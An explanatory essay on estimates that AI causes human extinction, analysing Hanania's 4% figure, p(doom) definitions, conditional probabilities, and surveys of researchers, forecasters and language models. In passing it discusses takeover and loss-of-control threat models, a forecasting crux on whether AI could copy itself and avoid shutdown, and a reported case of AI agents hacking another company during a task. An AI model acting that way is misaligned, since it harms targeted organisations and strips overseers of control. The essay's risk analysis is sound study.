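# The probability that AI causes human extinction, that this is preventable, and that twenty years can bring progress

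## The three-part estimate and what it says

Human extinction from artificial intelligence is the hypothetical outcome in which AI systems, or people using them, kill every human, or so many that the species later dies out. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, people who worry about this mostly imagine two routes. Someone might use a very capable system as a weapon, for instance to design a pathogen. Or people might lose control of a system that pursues goals its makers did not intend, a fault researchers call misalignment. For years this was a specialists' concern. Then in September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, wrote on X that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%, and the press reported his estimate.

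Many people think that figure far too high. Some of them still give a few per cent to the more complicated claim that AI would cause human extinction, that people could prevent it, and that work over the next twenty years can make real progress towards preventing it. A few per cent is much too little to count as accepting the claim, but it is hard to dismiss when the claim concerns everyone's death. It is also easy to misread, because people use the same "4%" for quantities that can differ by a factor of thousands.

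### Hanania's calculation

The political commentator Richard Hanania, in *AI Doomerism as Science Fiction*, published a calculation of nearly this form. He thinks the pessimists are probably wrong, and by combining eight possible reasons why they might be he arrives at a 12% chance that they are right. He then makes two deductions. There may be nothing anyone can do about the danger, which he puts at 40%. And even if a solution exists in theory, politics may keep people from reaching it, which he also puts at 40%. That leaves 60% at each step:

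0.12 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.0432, or about 4%.

Hanania describes the result as the chance that AI is an existential risk and that "we can do something about it". He says he made up the probabilities for his eight reasons, calls them arbitrary, and introduces the later ones with "maybe" and "let's say". He still thinks 4% is high enough that people should work on the problem. He disagrees with people who think that extinction is more likely than not, or that it follows from a few maxims about intelligence and power.

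He describes the first 40% as the possibility that AI will end humanity and that people are powerless to stop it. Taken literally, that is the chance of both happening, which cannot be 40% if the chance of humanity ending at all is 12%. The calculation only makes sense if he means there is a 40% chance that nothing would help, given that AI is going to end humanity. Similarly, the political factor must mean a 40% chance that politics blocks a solution, given that the danger is real and a solution exists.

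On that reading, Hanania's 12% splits into three parts. In 4.8% of cases, AI ends humanity and nothing could have stopped it. In another 2.9%, a solution exists but can't be adopted for political reasons. In the remaining 4.3%, people can prevent the outcome. His probability that AI is an existential danger therefore stays at 12% throughout, and the 4% is the share of that danger he thinks people can remove.

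He sets no date in the calculation, so the claim about twenty years needs another factor. This factor could replace the political one. If the chance of enough progress within two decades were 50% (a number chosen only to illustrate), the result would be 0.12 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 3.6%. Keeping the political factor as well would give about 2.2%. The choice depends on what counts as progress. If progress means only that researchers find a method that works, political failure could still prevent success, so the political factor should stay. If it also means that companies and governments have adopted the method, the chance of progress already accounts for political failure, and keeping both factors would count it twice.

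### Extinction, takeover and p(doom)

People in the field informally call a number like Hanania's 12% a p(doom), short for "probability of doom". It means someone's probability that AI causes a catastrophe from which humanity never recovers, though people differ on which catastrophes count. Amanda Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, defines it as the probability that AI causes human extinction. Axios reports that some people mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society.

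Extinction is the narrowest of these events. It means the death of all humans, or of so many that the species ends, and some forecasting questions define it as fewer than 5,000 survivors. An existential catastrophe is either extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Lasting disempowerment, in which people survive but can no longer decide anything important about their future, would qualify. The usual example is an AI takeover, in which AI systems govern the world without sharing human values or caring much about helping people. Only some takeovers would kill everyone.

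Paul Christiano's estimates show how much the choice of event matters. In *My views on “doom”* (2023), he gave several probabilities because the single question he kept getting had many answers. He put the probability of an AI takeover at 22%. For the ten years after the arrival of AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete, he gave an 11% probability that most humans would die because of a takeover and another 9% that most would die for other reasons, such as a more destructive war, for a total of 20%. He gave a 46% probability that humanity would have irreversibly messed up its future by the end of those ten years. Someone could accurately quote 11%, 20%, 22% or 46% as "Christiano's p(doom)". Even the 11% and 20% figures are not quite estimates of extinction, since by "most" he meant more than half.

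The event chosen for the first factor determines what the three-part estimate measures. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Richard Hanania reproduces results from a December 2024 survey of researchers that combined extinction with extreme disempowerment. Multiplying the median from such a survey by a chance of prevention overstates the probability of preventable extinction to the extent that the median includes futures in which people survive. A narrow question can lead to the opposite mistake. A commenter under *Existential risk from AI survey results* pointed out that a question about extinction by 2100 from "superintelligent AI" leaves out later catastrophes, catastrophes that people survive, and catastrophes from lesser systems.

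A forecast's date is as easy to misreport as the event it predicts. Hubinger wrote "within the next decade", but a few lines after quoting him, Shendruk gives the same 10% a deadline of 2030, which makes the forecast far more alarming. Hanania's 12% has no deadline, so comparing it with Hubinger's number requires a guess about how much of that risk falls in the next ten years. With that caveat, Hanania's 12%, not his 4%, is the figure to compare with Hubinger's "more than 10%". Hanania, the sceptic, and Hubinger, the worried insider, are therefore closer than their headlines suggest.

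These numbers are credences, or degrees of belief expressed as probabilities. They are not frequencies, because nobody has a collection of past worlds that built advanced AI and can count how many survived. Tim Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, describes the practice as making up a number. Christiano calls his figures best guesses, admits that they change from day to day, and advises readers to treat them as having half a significant figure. To discipline their guesses, people may start from a reference class, a set of past cases whose frequency serves as a first estimate for the new one. They may defer to superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in scored tournaments. They may also break the outcome into steps and multiply the probabilities, as Hanania did. There are rules for this last method.

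### Multiplying the parts

Let A stand for "AI would cause human extinction on the course the world is now on". Let B stand for "some added effort that people could actually make would prevent it", and C for "work in the next twenty years makes real headway on that effort". The probability that all of them are true is their joint probability, and it obeys an identity known as the chain rule:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

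The estimate is the product of three probabilities. The first is the chance that AI is on course to cause extinction. The second is the chance that added effort would prevent extinction if AI is on that course. The third is the chance of progress if the danger is real and effort could avert it. The second and third are conditional probabilities, meaning that each assumes something else is true.

The rule holds whether or not the claims are independent, so the common complaint that only the probabilities of independent claims can be multiplied is wrong as stated. The mistake is to use an unconditional probability where the rule requires a conditional one.

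An invented example shows roughly how large the error can be. Suppose there is an 80% chance that advanced AI is easy to make safe and a 20% chance that it is hard. If it is easy, the present course has a 2% chance of causing extinction, and added effort has a 95% chance of being enough to deal with the problem. If it is hard, those figures are 50% and 30%. Assume the two are independent within each case. The overall chance of extinction is then 0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 11.6%, which happens to be close to Hanania's number. The overall chance that added effort would be enough is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.3, or 82%. Multiplying 11.6% by 82% gives 9.5%.

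The correct joint probability is 0.8 × 0.02 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 4.5%, less than half that answer. Most of the extinction risk comes from the hard case, where effort usually fails, so the chance of prevention *given* a real danger is only 39%. The same error can affect real estimates. If AI does turn out to be on course to kill everyone, that is evidence that the problem is hard, and anyone who was optimistic about solving it should become less so. Hanania gives no reasoning that would show whether his 60% allows for this.

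The clause about headway can be read too weakly or too strongly. If headway means that researchers will publish useful results, it is close to certain and adds nothing. If it means that they will have solved the problem and everyone will have adopted the solution, it already implies that extinction was preventable, which makes B redundant. A useful definition falls between these and requires enough progress, early enough, to lower the chance of extinction by some stated amount. "Early enough" matters because the claim sets a twenty-year limit on the work but not on the catastrophe, so headway in year fifteen would not help if the catastrophe came in year eight.

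### Extinction on one course and not on another

Someone who says "AI will cause human extinction, and we can prevent it" is comparing two futures: extinction happens if people carry on in one way and does not happen if they do something else. As a forecast of a single future, the sentence would be odd, because if extinction happens, nobody prevented it.

*Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), a set of interviews with people in the field, asked participants to imagine that an existential catastrophe would have happened without any effort from the AI safety community, but that the community's actions prevented it, and then to say what the community had done. The interviews separately asked for a best guess at the probability of an existential catastrophe. That probability is different from the probability of the imagined scenario, and someone could give a high estimate for either and a low estimate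 for the other.

Let D0 be the event that AI causes human extinction if prevention efforts continue as now expected, with nothing added. Let D1 be the event that it does so if people make some specified added effort. P(D0) is the baseline risk. An extinction is preventable by that effort when D0 is true and D1 is false.

Every case of D0 is either one where extinction happens on both courses or one where the effort averts it. Every case of D1 is either one where extinction happens on both courses or one where the effort brings it about. So:

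P(D0) = P(D0 and D1) + P(D0 and not D1)

P(D1) = P(D0 and D1) + P(D1 and not D0)

Subtracting the lower line from the upper one removes the shared term and leaves

P(D0) − P(D1) = P(D0 and not D1) − P(D1 and not D0).

The fall in risk equals the chance that the effort saves humanity minus the chance that it dooms humanity. Here is a made-up example with a baseline risk of 10%:

| | Extinct with added effort | Not extinct with added effort | Total |
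|---|---|---|---|
| **Extinct on the baseline course** | 6% | 4% | 10% |
| **Not extinct on the baseline course** | 1% | 89% | 90% |
| **Total** | 7% | 93% | 100% |

The effort averts extinction in 4% of cases and causes it in 1%, so it lowers the risk by three percentage points, from 10% to 7%. A 4% chance that this work saves us is therefore not the same as a four-point reduction in risk.

The 1% covers cases where trying to prevent extinction unintentionally causes it, which are not hard to imagine. A technique that makes AI systems more obedient also makes them easier to sell, so companies might release powerful systems sooner. Restrictions that bind careful developers could let careless ones take the lead. Hanania fears instead that frightened politicians will hold AI back indefinitely and leave humanity too stupid to survive a superbug or a nuclear war. Strictly, that does not belong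 in the table, which counts only extinctions from AI. Anyone who cares about extinction from any cause would need D0 and D1 to cover all causes, and Hanania's scenario would then belong in the same cell as the 1%.

Hanania's calculation leaves out the possibility that efforts to prevent extinction backfire. It starts with a 12% risk of extinction and subtracts 4.3% for the chance that the threat is both real and preventable, which leaves a 7.7% risk even if people do what they can. A person can hold all three estimates without contradiction.

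In an August 2019 interview, Adam Gleave, then a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley, divided the possibilities in a similar way. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Adam Gleave* reports that he saw about a 10% chance that AI safety is very hard, in the way argued by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group known for its pessimism, and a 20–30% chance that it would almost certainly be solved by default. In the remaining 60–70%, he thought the work people were doing had some impact. That figure isn't comparable to Hanania's 4%, because Gleave did not multiply by a probability of extinction or set a twenty-year limit, and "some impact" is a lower bar than saving the species. But both men think effort matters only if the problem is neither hopeless nor easy.

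Knowing the risk on both courses is not enough to fill in the table. With the earlier figures of 10% without the effort and 7% with it, the effort might save humanity in 3% of cases and never backfire. It might also save humanity in all 10% of the cases where the baseline ends in extinction, but cause extinction in another 7% where humanity would otherwise have survived. Both possibilities lower the risk by three points, as does everything in between. Experience won't settle which is right, because people will see the outcome of only one course. If humanity is still here in 2100, optimists will be able to say that there was no danger, and the people who worked on the problem will be able to say that they averted it.

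### Which baseline

P(D0) depends on how much prevention the baseline already includes, and people who quote a p(doom) seldom say how much they assume. When readers of his post asked, Christiano replied that his published numbers took into account that people would do their best to prevent the risk. All things considered, he gave a 15% chance to a takeover by AI systems that humans had built, but he would give something like 50% if nobody made any effort to avoid one.

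If the baseline is "no effort" and the added effort is whatever people will in fact make, then by the identity above, the chance that those efforts avert a takeover is at least 50% minus 15%, or 35%. That is more than twice his 15% probability that a takeover happens at all. The two figures are consistent because the 15% is the risk that remains after the expected efforts, while the 35% is the chance that those efforts prevent a takeover that would otherwise have happened. The 35% also fits the rule that a joint probability can't exceed the probability of any of its parts, because the relevant part is the 50% chance of a takeover with no effort.

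A joint estimate of 4% therefore means little until its author names the baseline. It includes everything that safety researchers and regulators are already likely to do if the baseline is a world with no effort, but only what extra work could achieve if the baseline is the expected course. A reader commenting under Hanania's later post made a related point about low forecasts in general, which is that some optimists are presumably counting on governments to ban or seriously curb the technology. Citing their low numbers as a reason for governments to do nothing would be circular.

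The expected course is the more useful baseline for anyone deciding whether to do more, so from here on "baseline risk" means the risk on that course. A world of no effort is also hard to define, as Christiano noticed in his own answer. A company that fixes a dangerous fault because customers would not otherwise buy the product is making an effort of a kind, and he doubted that "no effort" described a fully coherent alternative. None of Hanania's eight reasons for doubt is that people will see the danger coming and work hard to stop it. The nearest is that alignment might turn out to be trivial. His 12% therefore looks more like a figure for a world that makes no special effort, and if so, part of his 4% reflects work that will happen anyway.

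### What the 4% could be a probability of

Even if the baseline is clear, a person who says "4%" might mean the chance that all three claims are true, the amount by which some collective effort lowers the risk, or the amount by which they could lower it themselves.

Hanania's 4% is the chance that all three claims are true. "We can do something about it" is true if some feasible effort would work, even if nobody knows which one. A particular programme may therefore reduce the risk by less than 4 percentage points. For example, extinction might be preventable in 4% of cases, half of them only by an international agreement and the other half only by a technical discovery. A programme of pure research would then save humanity in at most 2% of cases. If it also backfired in 0.5% of cases, it would reduce the risk by at most 1.5 points. In general, the chance that something would work is at least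 as large as the chance that a given programme works, which is at least as large as that programme's net effect. So on Hanania's estimate, no single programme can reduce the baseline risk by more than 4 points, but the estimate can't be used to work out how much a given programme would reduce it.

The size of the programme also matters. Researchers who compare causes define tractability as how much a problem shrinks with a given increase in effort, often a doubling. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a field of 1,000 people faces a baseline risk of 10%, and that each doubling of the field removes a tenth of the remaining risk. Growing to 2,000 people would lower the risk to 9%, and growing to 4,000 would lower it to 8.1%. The field would have to grow more than tenfold to reach the 7% in the earlier example.

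The doubling from 1,000 to 2,000 people lowers the risk by one percentage point, an average of one chance in 100,000 for each newcomer. Each of the 2,000 people in the next doubling accounts for less than half as much on average. Individuals may do far better or worse. AI Impacts records that Gleave thought a few additional people could have very high leverage, especially if they got the wider AI research community to pay attention to the important problems. But even someone with a hundred times the first group's average effect would make a difference of 0.1%, far less than 4%.

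Hanania goes from the 4% to the view that people should work on the problem. He may well be right, but he skips some steps. He would need to know which work to do, how much of the preventable risk it would remove, and how much one more person would add. The chance that one more person makes the difference is small enough for critics to raise the objection called Pascal's mugging, that anyone who multiplies tiny probabilities by enormous stakes can be talked into almost anything. The same beliefs could lead someone to both the 4%, which is not a tiny probability, and a one in 100,000 chance of making the difference personally, which might be.

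## What surveys and forecasters say about extinction from AI

Pollsters and forecasting groups have asked about the chance that AI would cause human extinction more than about the other two factors in the estimate. The answers range from about 0.1% to more than 50%. Some of that range is real disagreement, but a good deal of it depends on who answered and which event they had in mind, because most surveys ask about extinction together with other disasters.

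### What AI researchers answer

The largest source is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI. Katja Grace, who leads it at the research group AI Impacts, writes in the group's *FAQ* that she ran it in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Her team collected the fourth round of answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. For that round, the team wrote to 19,874 people who had published in 2023 in one of six leading venues for AI research, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio. About one in ten replied, and 1,580 respondents remained after the team removed people it had invited by mistake.

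For the main question, respondents estimated the probability that future advances in AI will either drive humanity extinct or leave it permanently and severely disempowered. The median answer was 10%. The mean was higher, at 18.3%, because a minority gave very large figures. Across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10% and 26% gave at least 25%.

Hanania puts the quartiles of a December 2024 survey at 1%, 10% and 25%. The upper two fit Portfolio's figures, so he is almost certainly describing the same survey. Portfolio gives no lower quartile, so the 1% comes only from Hanania's post. If that figure is right, a quarter of the researchers put the chance at 1% or less, and another quarter put it at 25% or more.

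The 10% covers both extinction and disempowerment, but people often repeat it as the probability that everyone dies. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), for example, Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute describes the median view as "something like a 10% chance that this technology kills us all". Someone who gives extinction 1% and disempowerment 9% and someone who gives extinction 9% and disempowerment 1% would both answer 10%. The question also has no deadline, so an answer of 10% may refer to this century or to the next thousand years.

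*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports the 2023 round, which used the same question. It surveyed 2,778 researchers, and the 1,321 who answered this question gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. Over the following year the median doubled to 10%, but the mean rose by only about two points. A small shift in opinion can double the median because people answer such questions in round numbers. More than four in ten respondents already answered 10% or above in 2023, so a move up from 5% by fewer than one in ten would have been enough to bring the median to 10%.

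Small changes in wording had effects about as large as that year did. In 2023, some respondents were asked about extinction or disempowerment resulting specifically from people's inability to control advanced AI. Their median answer was 10%, twice that for the general question about AI advances causing extinction or disempowerment, although the specific outcome can't be more likely than the general one. Different people answered the two versions, so no individual necessarily gave inconsistent answers. Naming a concrete cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine. Adding a deadline ought to lower the answer, but IFLScience's *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity* reports the same 5% median for a version limited to the next hundred years.

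Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports critics' complaints about how the survey frames its questions and about its funding links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and now treats AI as one of the main threats to humanity. Grace replies in the AI Impacts piece that misunderstandings have led people to underrate the method. I think the funding is a weaker objection than the response rate. Nine out of ten people invited in 2024 did not answer, and worry about AI might have made people either more or less likely to respond. Portfolio notes that the leading AI companies now publish less in the venues from which the team drew its list, so their researchers are probably underrepresented. The answers also predate the AI developments of 2025 and 2026.

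Two newer polls are much smaller. The news site Cybernews questioned 103 researchers online between 1 and 9 October 2026. According to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*, more than four in ten gave at least a 10% chance to a catastrophe caused by AI this century. That is not far from the 51% in Grace's survey, though "catastrophe" is vaguer than extinction or disempowerment. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 48.5% of the same respondents expected AI's long-term effect on humanity to be fairly or very good, and 9.7% expected it to be extremely bad. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported in November on what appears to be the same poll, in which more than half of the respondents favoured slowing or stopping the most advanced AI development.

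The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts how likely AI is to cause human extinction, or a comparable permanent loss of human control, before 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* summarises the replies. Three mathematics professors at Chalmers University of Technology gave between 60% and 80%. Others called the risk low and the evidence for it very weak, and a third group said that nobody knows enough to give a number. Most surveys don't record that last view, because they ask for a percentage and people who don't want to give one can only leave the answer blank.

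Sceptics of these estimates often cite a survey by researchers at University College London, which asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about what worried them. Only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* presents this as evidence that most of the field worries about nearer harms, though it acknowledges that a larger group mentioned the control or alignment of future systems. The finding doesn't conflict with a median of 10%, because a researcher can believe AI has some chance of causing extinction and still worry more about something else.

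### What forecasters answer

Forecasters give lower figures, and they usually answer narrower questions. The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, it asked them about a catastrophe, directly caused by AI, that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. Such a catastrophe could leave more than seven billion survivors.

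The institute asked for separate forecasts under different assumptions about progress. In its slow scenario, AI in 2030 is merely a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's answers:

| Deadline | Slow progress by 2030 | Rapid progress by 2030 |
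|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

These are conditional probabilities, so neither column is the panel's overall estimate. Giving each scenario an even chance and ignoring anything in between would produce an estimate of 6% by 2100. In their written comments, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would grow large enough to kill a tenth of humanity. Some expected smaller disasters to trigger protective rules first, so their estimates already included a good deal of prevention.

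The main source on extinction itself is still the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. According to the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the tournament ran from June to October 2022 and brought together superforecasters and experts on the various threats. Ezra Karger, an economist at the institute, explains in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that the organisers asked separately about extinction and about the death of at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median superforecaster put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. For the lesser catastrophe, their figures were 2.13% and 12%.

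A forecasting tournament normally rewards people for being right, but the organisers couldn't wait until 2100 to pay participants, and nobody could be paid after an extinction. For the distant questions they therefore used reciprocal scoring. Participants gave their own probabilities and also predicted what the other participants would say, earning more the closer those predictions were. This is meant to encourage effort, because if everyone else is thinking carefully, the best way to predict their answers is to think carefully about the question yourself. But it also rewards knowing the group's conventional view, even when that view is wrong.

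The method can also confuse readers of the results, who may mistake a prediction of what other people will conclude for the probability that those people are right. The Forecasting Research Institute later revised its first report on the expert panel after a critic who writes as titotal objected that it had mishandled a question of this sort, according to the updates under *Introducing LEAP*.

Some of the tournament's shorter-term questions have since been resolved, and they show that both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts. In July 2025, AI systems performed at gold-medal standard on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils. Superforecasters had given that a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. The tournament ended a month before the release of ChatGPT, which partly excuses the underestimates, but also means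 that the best-known extinction forecasts come from people who had not seen most of what AI can now do.

The superforecasters' mistake about the pace of AI progress is a good reason to raise their 0.38% estimate of extinction, perhaps by several times, but not to 10%. The 2026 panel offers a rough guide, since its experts thought a catastrophe by 2100 was about five times as likely after rapid progress as after slow progress. Multiplying 0.38% by five gives 1.9%, still below the 3% that the experts gave in 2022. This calculation errs on the high side, because it assumes that the superforecasters had been counting only on slow progress.

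### People close to the problem

The highest figures come from people who have chosen to work on the danger or to hear about it. In February 2026, the organisers of a summit on existential security asked attendees, who included leaders of AI safety organisations, for the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The 59 people who agreed to share their answers gave a median of 25% and a mean of 34%. A commenter under *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* pointed out that such a result is hard to interpret because people's views on the risk affect who ends up at such a summit. People who think very advanced AI is far off have less reason to go into AI safety, and people who worry mainly about present harms tend to call themselves AI ethicists and not attend.

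*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how the audience at a Harvard University event answered a slightly changed version of the AI Impacts question before the event began. The median answer was in the 40% to 60% band, about ten times the 5% that AI researchers gave in 2023. The paper attributes the gap partly to self-selection and partly to differences in timing and in the questions. The Harvard version added a parenthesis about AI advancing "unimpeded", which rules out some of the prevention that other respondents may have assumed. It also asked people to choose a band instead of writing in a number, and those with no idea may choose one in the middle.

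The worried may still be right. People may join a field because they have seen good evidence that others have missed, and doctors who specialise in a disease know more about it than the public does. But when people join a field because certain arguments persuaded them, their median estimate isn't an independent check on those arguments.

The estimates publicized in September 2026 have the same weakness. They are also stronger claims than the surveys' 10%, because they cover only extinction and only the next ten years. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) quotes Evan Hubinger's forecast correctly in the text, but the summary above it shortens the deadline to "this decade". Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told the BBC's *Newsnight* the same month that 10% within a decade was not an unreasonable estimate. According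 to IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, he also said that "nobody knows how to estimate it". NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* omitted that caveat and reported him as saying that there is a 10% chance.

Hubinger's estimate is much further from the forecasting panel's than the percentages suggest. Even assuming rapid progress, the panel's median expert gave a 5% chance that a tenth of humanity would die by 2050. Hubinger gives more than twice that chance to everyone dying by 2036.

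One reason may be that people inside the companies use such numbers differently. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) explains that a p(doom) of 10% can be shorthand inside a laboratory for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. On that reading, Hubinger and Hinton mean they can't rule extinction out and the chance isn't tiny, which is compatible with a careful estimate of 3%. The same article quotes Paul Christiano, who had just joined OpenAI's board, as expecting a permanent loss of control if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment. His prediction is conditional, so it can't be used as an overall probability, and he didn't give one there.

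People in this debate use "10%" for the chance of very different events, so the number means little on its own. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk to have more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 under business as usual. But the threshold for "catastrophic" was roughly a million deaths or 100 billion dollars in losses, so a bad enough computer failure could meet it without killing anyone. NDTV presents that result alongside Hinton's figure as a less alarming estimate, as though both concerned the same event. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* uses a threshold of ten million deaths, and 40% of its 111 national security experts saw at least a 5% chance of AI causing that. Both results are reasons to take AI seriously, but neither is an estimate of the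 probability that AI causes human extinction.

### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether enough conversation would bring the two sides together, as it should if they merely misunderstood each other. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe this "adversarial collaboration", a joint project by people who disagree, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. They recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 concerned participants, all experts on the subject. Over eight weeks the participants read background material, made forecasts, and argued online and by video call. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

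They estimated the probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI by 2100, under an unusually strict definition. Humanity must either go extinct or collapse so badly that, for at least a million years, the population stays below one million or the world economy below a trillion dollars a year. A future in which AI systems rule over several billion powerless but living people in a rich economy wouldn't count. The answers are therefore closer to estimates of extinction than the AI Impacts figures are.

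The median estimate went from 0.10% to 0.12% among sceptics and from 25% to 20% among concerned participants. The concerned group's median was still more than 150 times as high, and the arguments did not cause all of even this small change. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, three of them because politicians and the public had begun to pay attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4, which led them to expect more prevention.

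Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so the disagreement did not come from misunderstanding. They also largely agreed that powerful AI is coming. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. They disagreed about how soon AI would go far beyond human ability in every field, how often AI systems would develop goals that might lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill every last person, and how well society would respond. These disagreements stemmed from different starting points. Sceptics began from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while concerned participants began from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. Concerned participants were also more willing to trust a theoretical argument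 with many steps.

Participants also looked for *cruxes*, questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change people's minds about 2100. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. For the pair of opponents in the middle of the range, learning the answer would on average shrink the gap from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. Sceptics said that real demonstrations would move them more than theory. In the summer of 2026, about 700 AI agents inside OpenAI hacked into another company, the Los Angeles Times reports. This was only a partial demonstration, because breaking into a company during a task is not the same as spreading freely and resisting shutdown.

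The gap was much smaller when the question covered the next thousand years and a wider set of outcomes, including a halving of the population and very low human well-being. The sceptics then gave a median of 30% and the concerned 40%. The median sceptic expected that AI would displace humans as the main force deciding the future in 2450, and the median concerned participant expected this in 2045. So an estimate with no deadline, such as Hanania's 12%, could come from someone who would also give 0.12% for this century. Several sceptics didn't find their own numbers comforting, and one wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

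The organisers chose only 22 people, and chose them because they disagreed, so the medians don't represent any wider group. The experiment is better evidence about the disagreement than about the risk. It suggests that someone who gives a very low figure may have read the same arguments as someone who gives a high one, and understood them equally well.

### Asking the language models

In November 2026 Julian Kauk, a researcher at the University of Jena, sent the AI Impacts question word for word to language models from 33 developers. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) analyses the output of 241 of the models and reports a median of 10.0%. The middle 90% of the models fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, whereas the middle 90% of human researchers in 2023 ranged from 0% to 70%. Loss of control over AI was listed as the most likely cause in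 88% of the answers.

It would be a mistake to read this as 241 forecasters reaching a consensus. Kauk warns that the models probably echo their training data, which may include the published surveys, and the choices developers made in training them to behave well. In 18% of the explanations, the text referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. Models trained on much the same text will share the same errors, and adding more of them doesn't make the errors cancel out. A standard formula shows how fast the benefit disappears. If *n* estimates are equally noisy and the errors of any two have a correlation of *r*, together they are worth

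*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

independent estimates. With 241 models and a correlation of 0.5, a value chosen for illustration, that comes to about two. The formula applies to people as well. Researchers who have read the same books and each other's p(doom)s are worth fewer opinions than their number suggests.

Kauk did find patterns that simple copying wouldn't obviously produce. The typical estimate rose from 7.0% among the cheapest models to 13.2% among the most expensive, and price is a rough guide to ability. Letting models reason for longer hardly changed their best guess but raised the top of the range they gave. He says these patterns are consistent with more capable systems having some knowledge of what they can do, but don't prove it. He suggests training models on data that leave out the published estimates and asking them again. Until someone does that, the 10% estimate adds almost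 nothing to what people have already written.

### Is a low estimate an outlier?

The table below separates answers about extinction alone from answers about extinction or some other permanent loss. All are medians except Hubinger's and Hinton's, which are individual views.

| Who answered | Source | Deadline | Extinction alone | Extinction or other permanent loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Forecasting Research Institute | 2100 | 0.38% | |
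| AI experts in the same tournament, 2022 | Forecasting Research Institute | 2100 | 3% | |
| Hinton, September 2026 | IBTimes Australia | within a decade | about 10% | |
| Hubinger, September 2026 | Los Angeles Times | within a decade | more than 10% | |
| 11 sceptics, 2023 | Rosenberg and colleagues | 2100 | | 0.12% (strict definition) |
| 11 concerned participants, 2023 | Rosenberg and colleagues | 2100 | | 20% (strict definition) |
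| AI researchers, 2023 | Grace and colleagues | none | | 5% |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Portfolio | none | | 10% |
| AI safety leaders, February 2026 | *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* | 2100 | | 25% |
| Audience at Harvard | *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* | none | | about 50% |
| 241 language models, November 2026 | Kauk | none | | 10% |

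The column for extinction alone has few entries, and its only group forecasts are four years old. The 2026 panel can help update them. In the 2022 tournament, the experts' figure for extinction was a quarter of their figure for a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity. If the same ratio held for the 2026 panel, its range of 2% to 10% for such a catastrophe by 2100 would imply a 0.5% to 2.5% chance of extinction. This conversion is rough, because the panels had different members and a ratio of two medians may not match any one person's beliefs. Still, it suggests that the typical expert forecaster continues to put the chance of extinction this century at a few percent or less.

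An estimate of 1% for extinction by 2100 is therefore not an outlier. It is more than twice the superforecasters' median and a third of the experts'. Even 0.1% is close to the estimates of some sceptics in the adversarial collaboration, though it would be as unusual at a summit on existential security as 25% would be among superforecasters.

Hanania's 12% is not a low estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction. It is close to the median AI researcher's estimate if he means extinction or disempowerment with no deadline, and several times higher than the forecasters' estimates if he means literal extinction this century.

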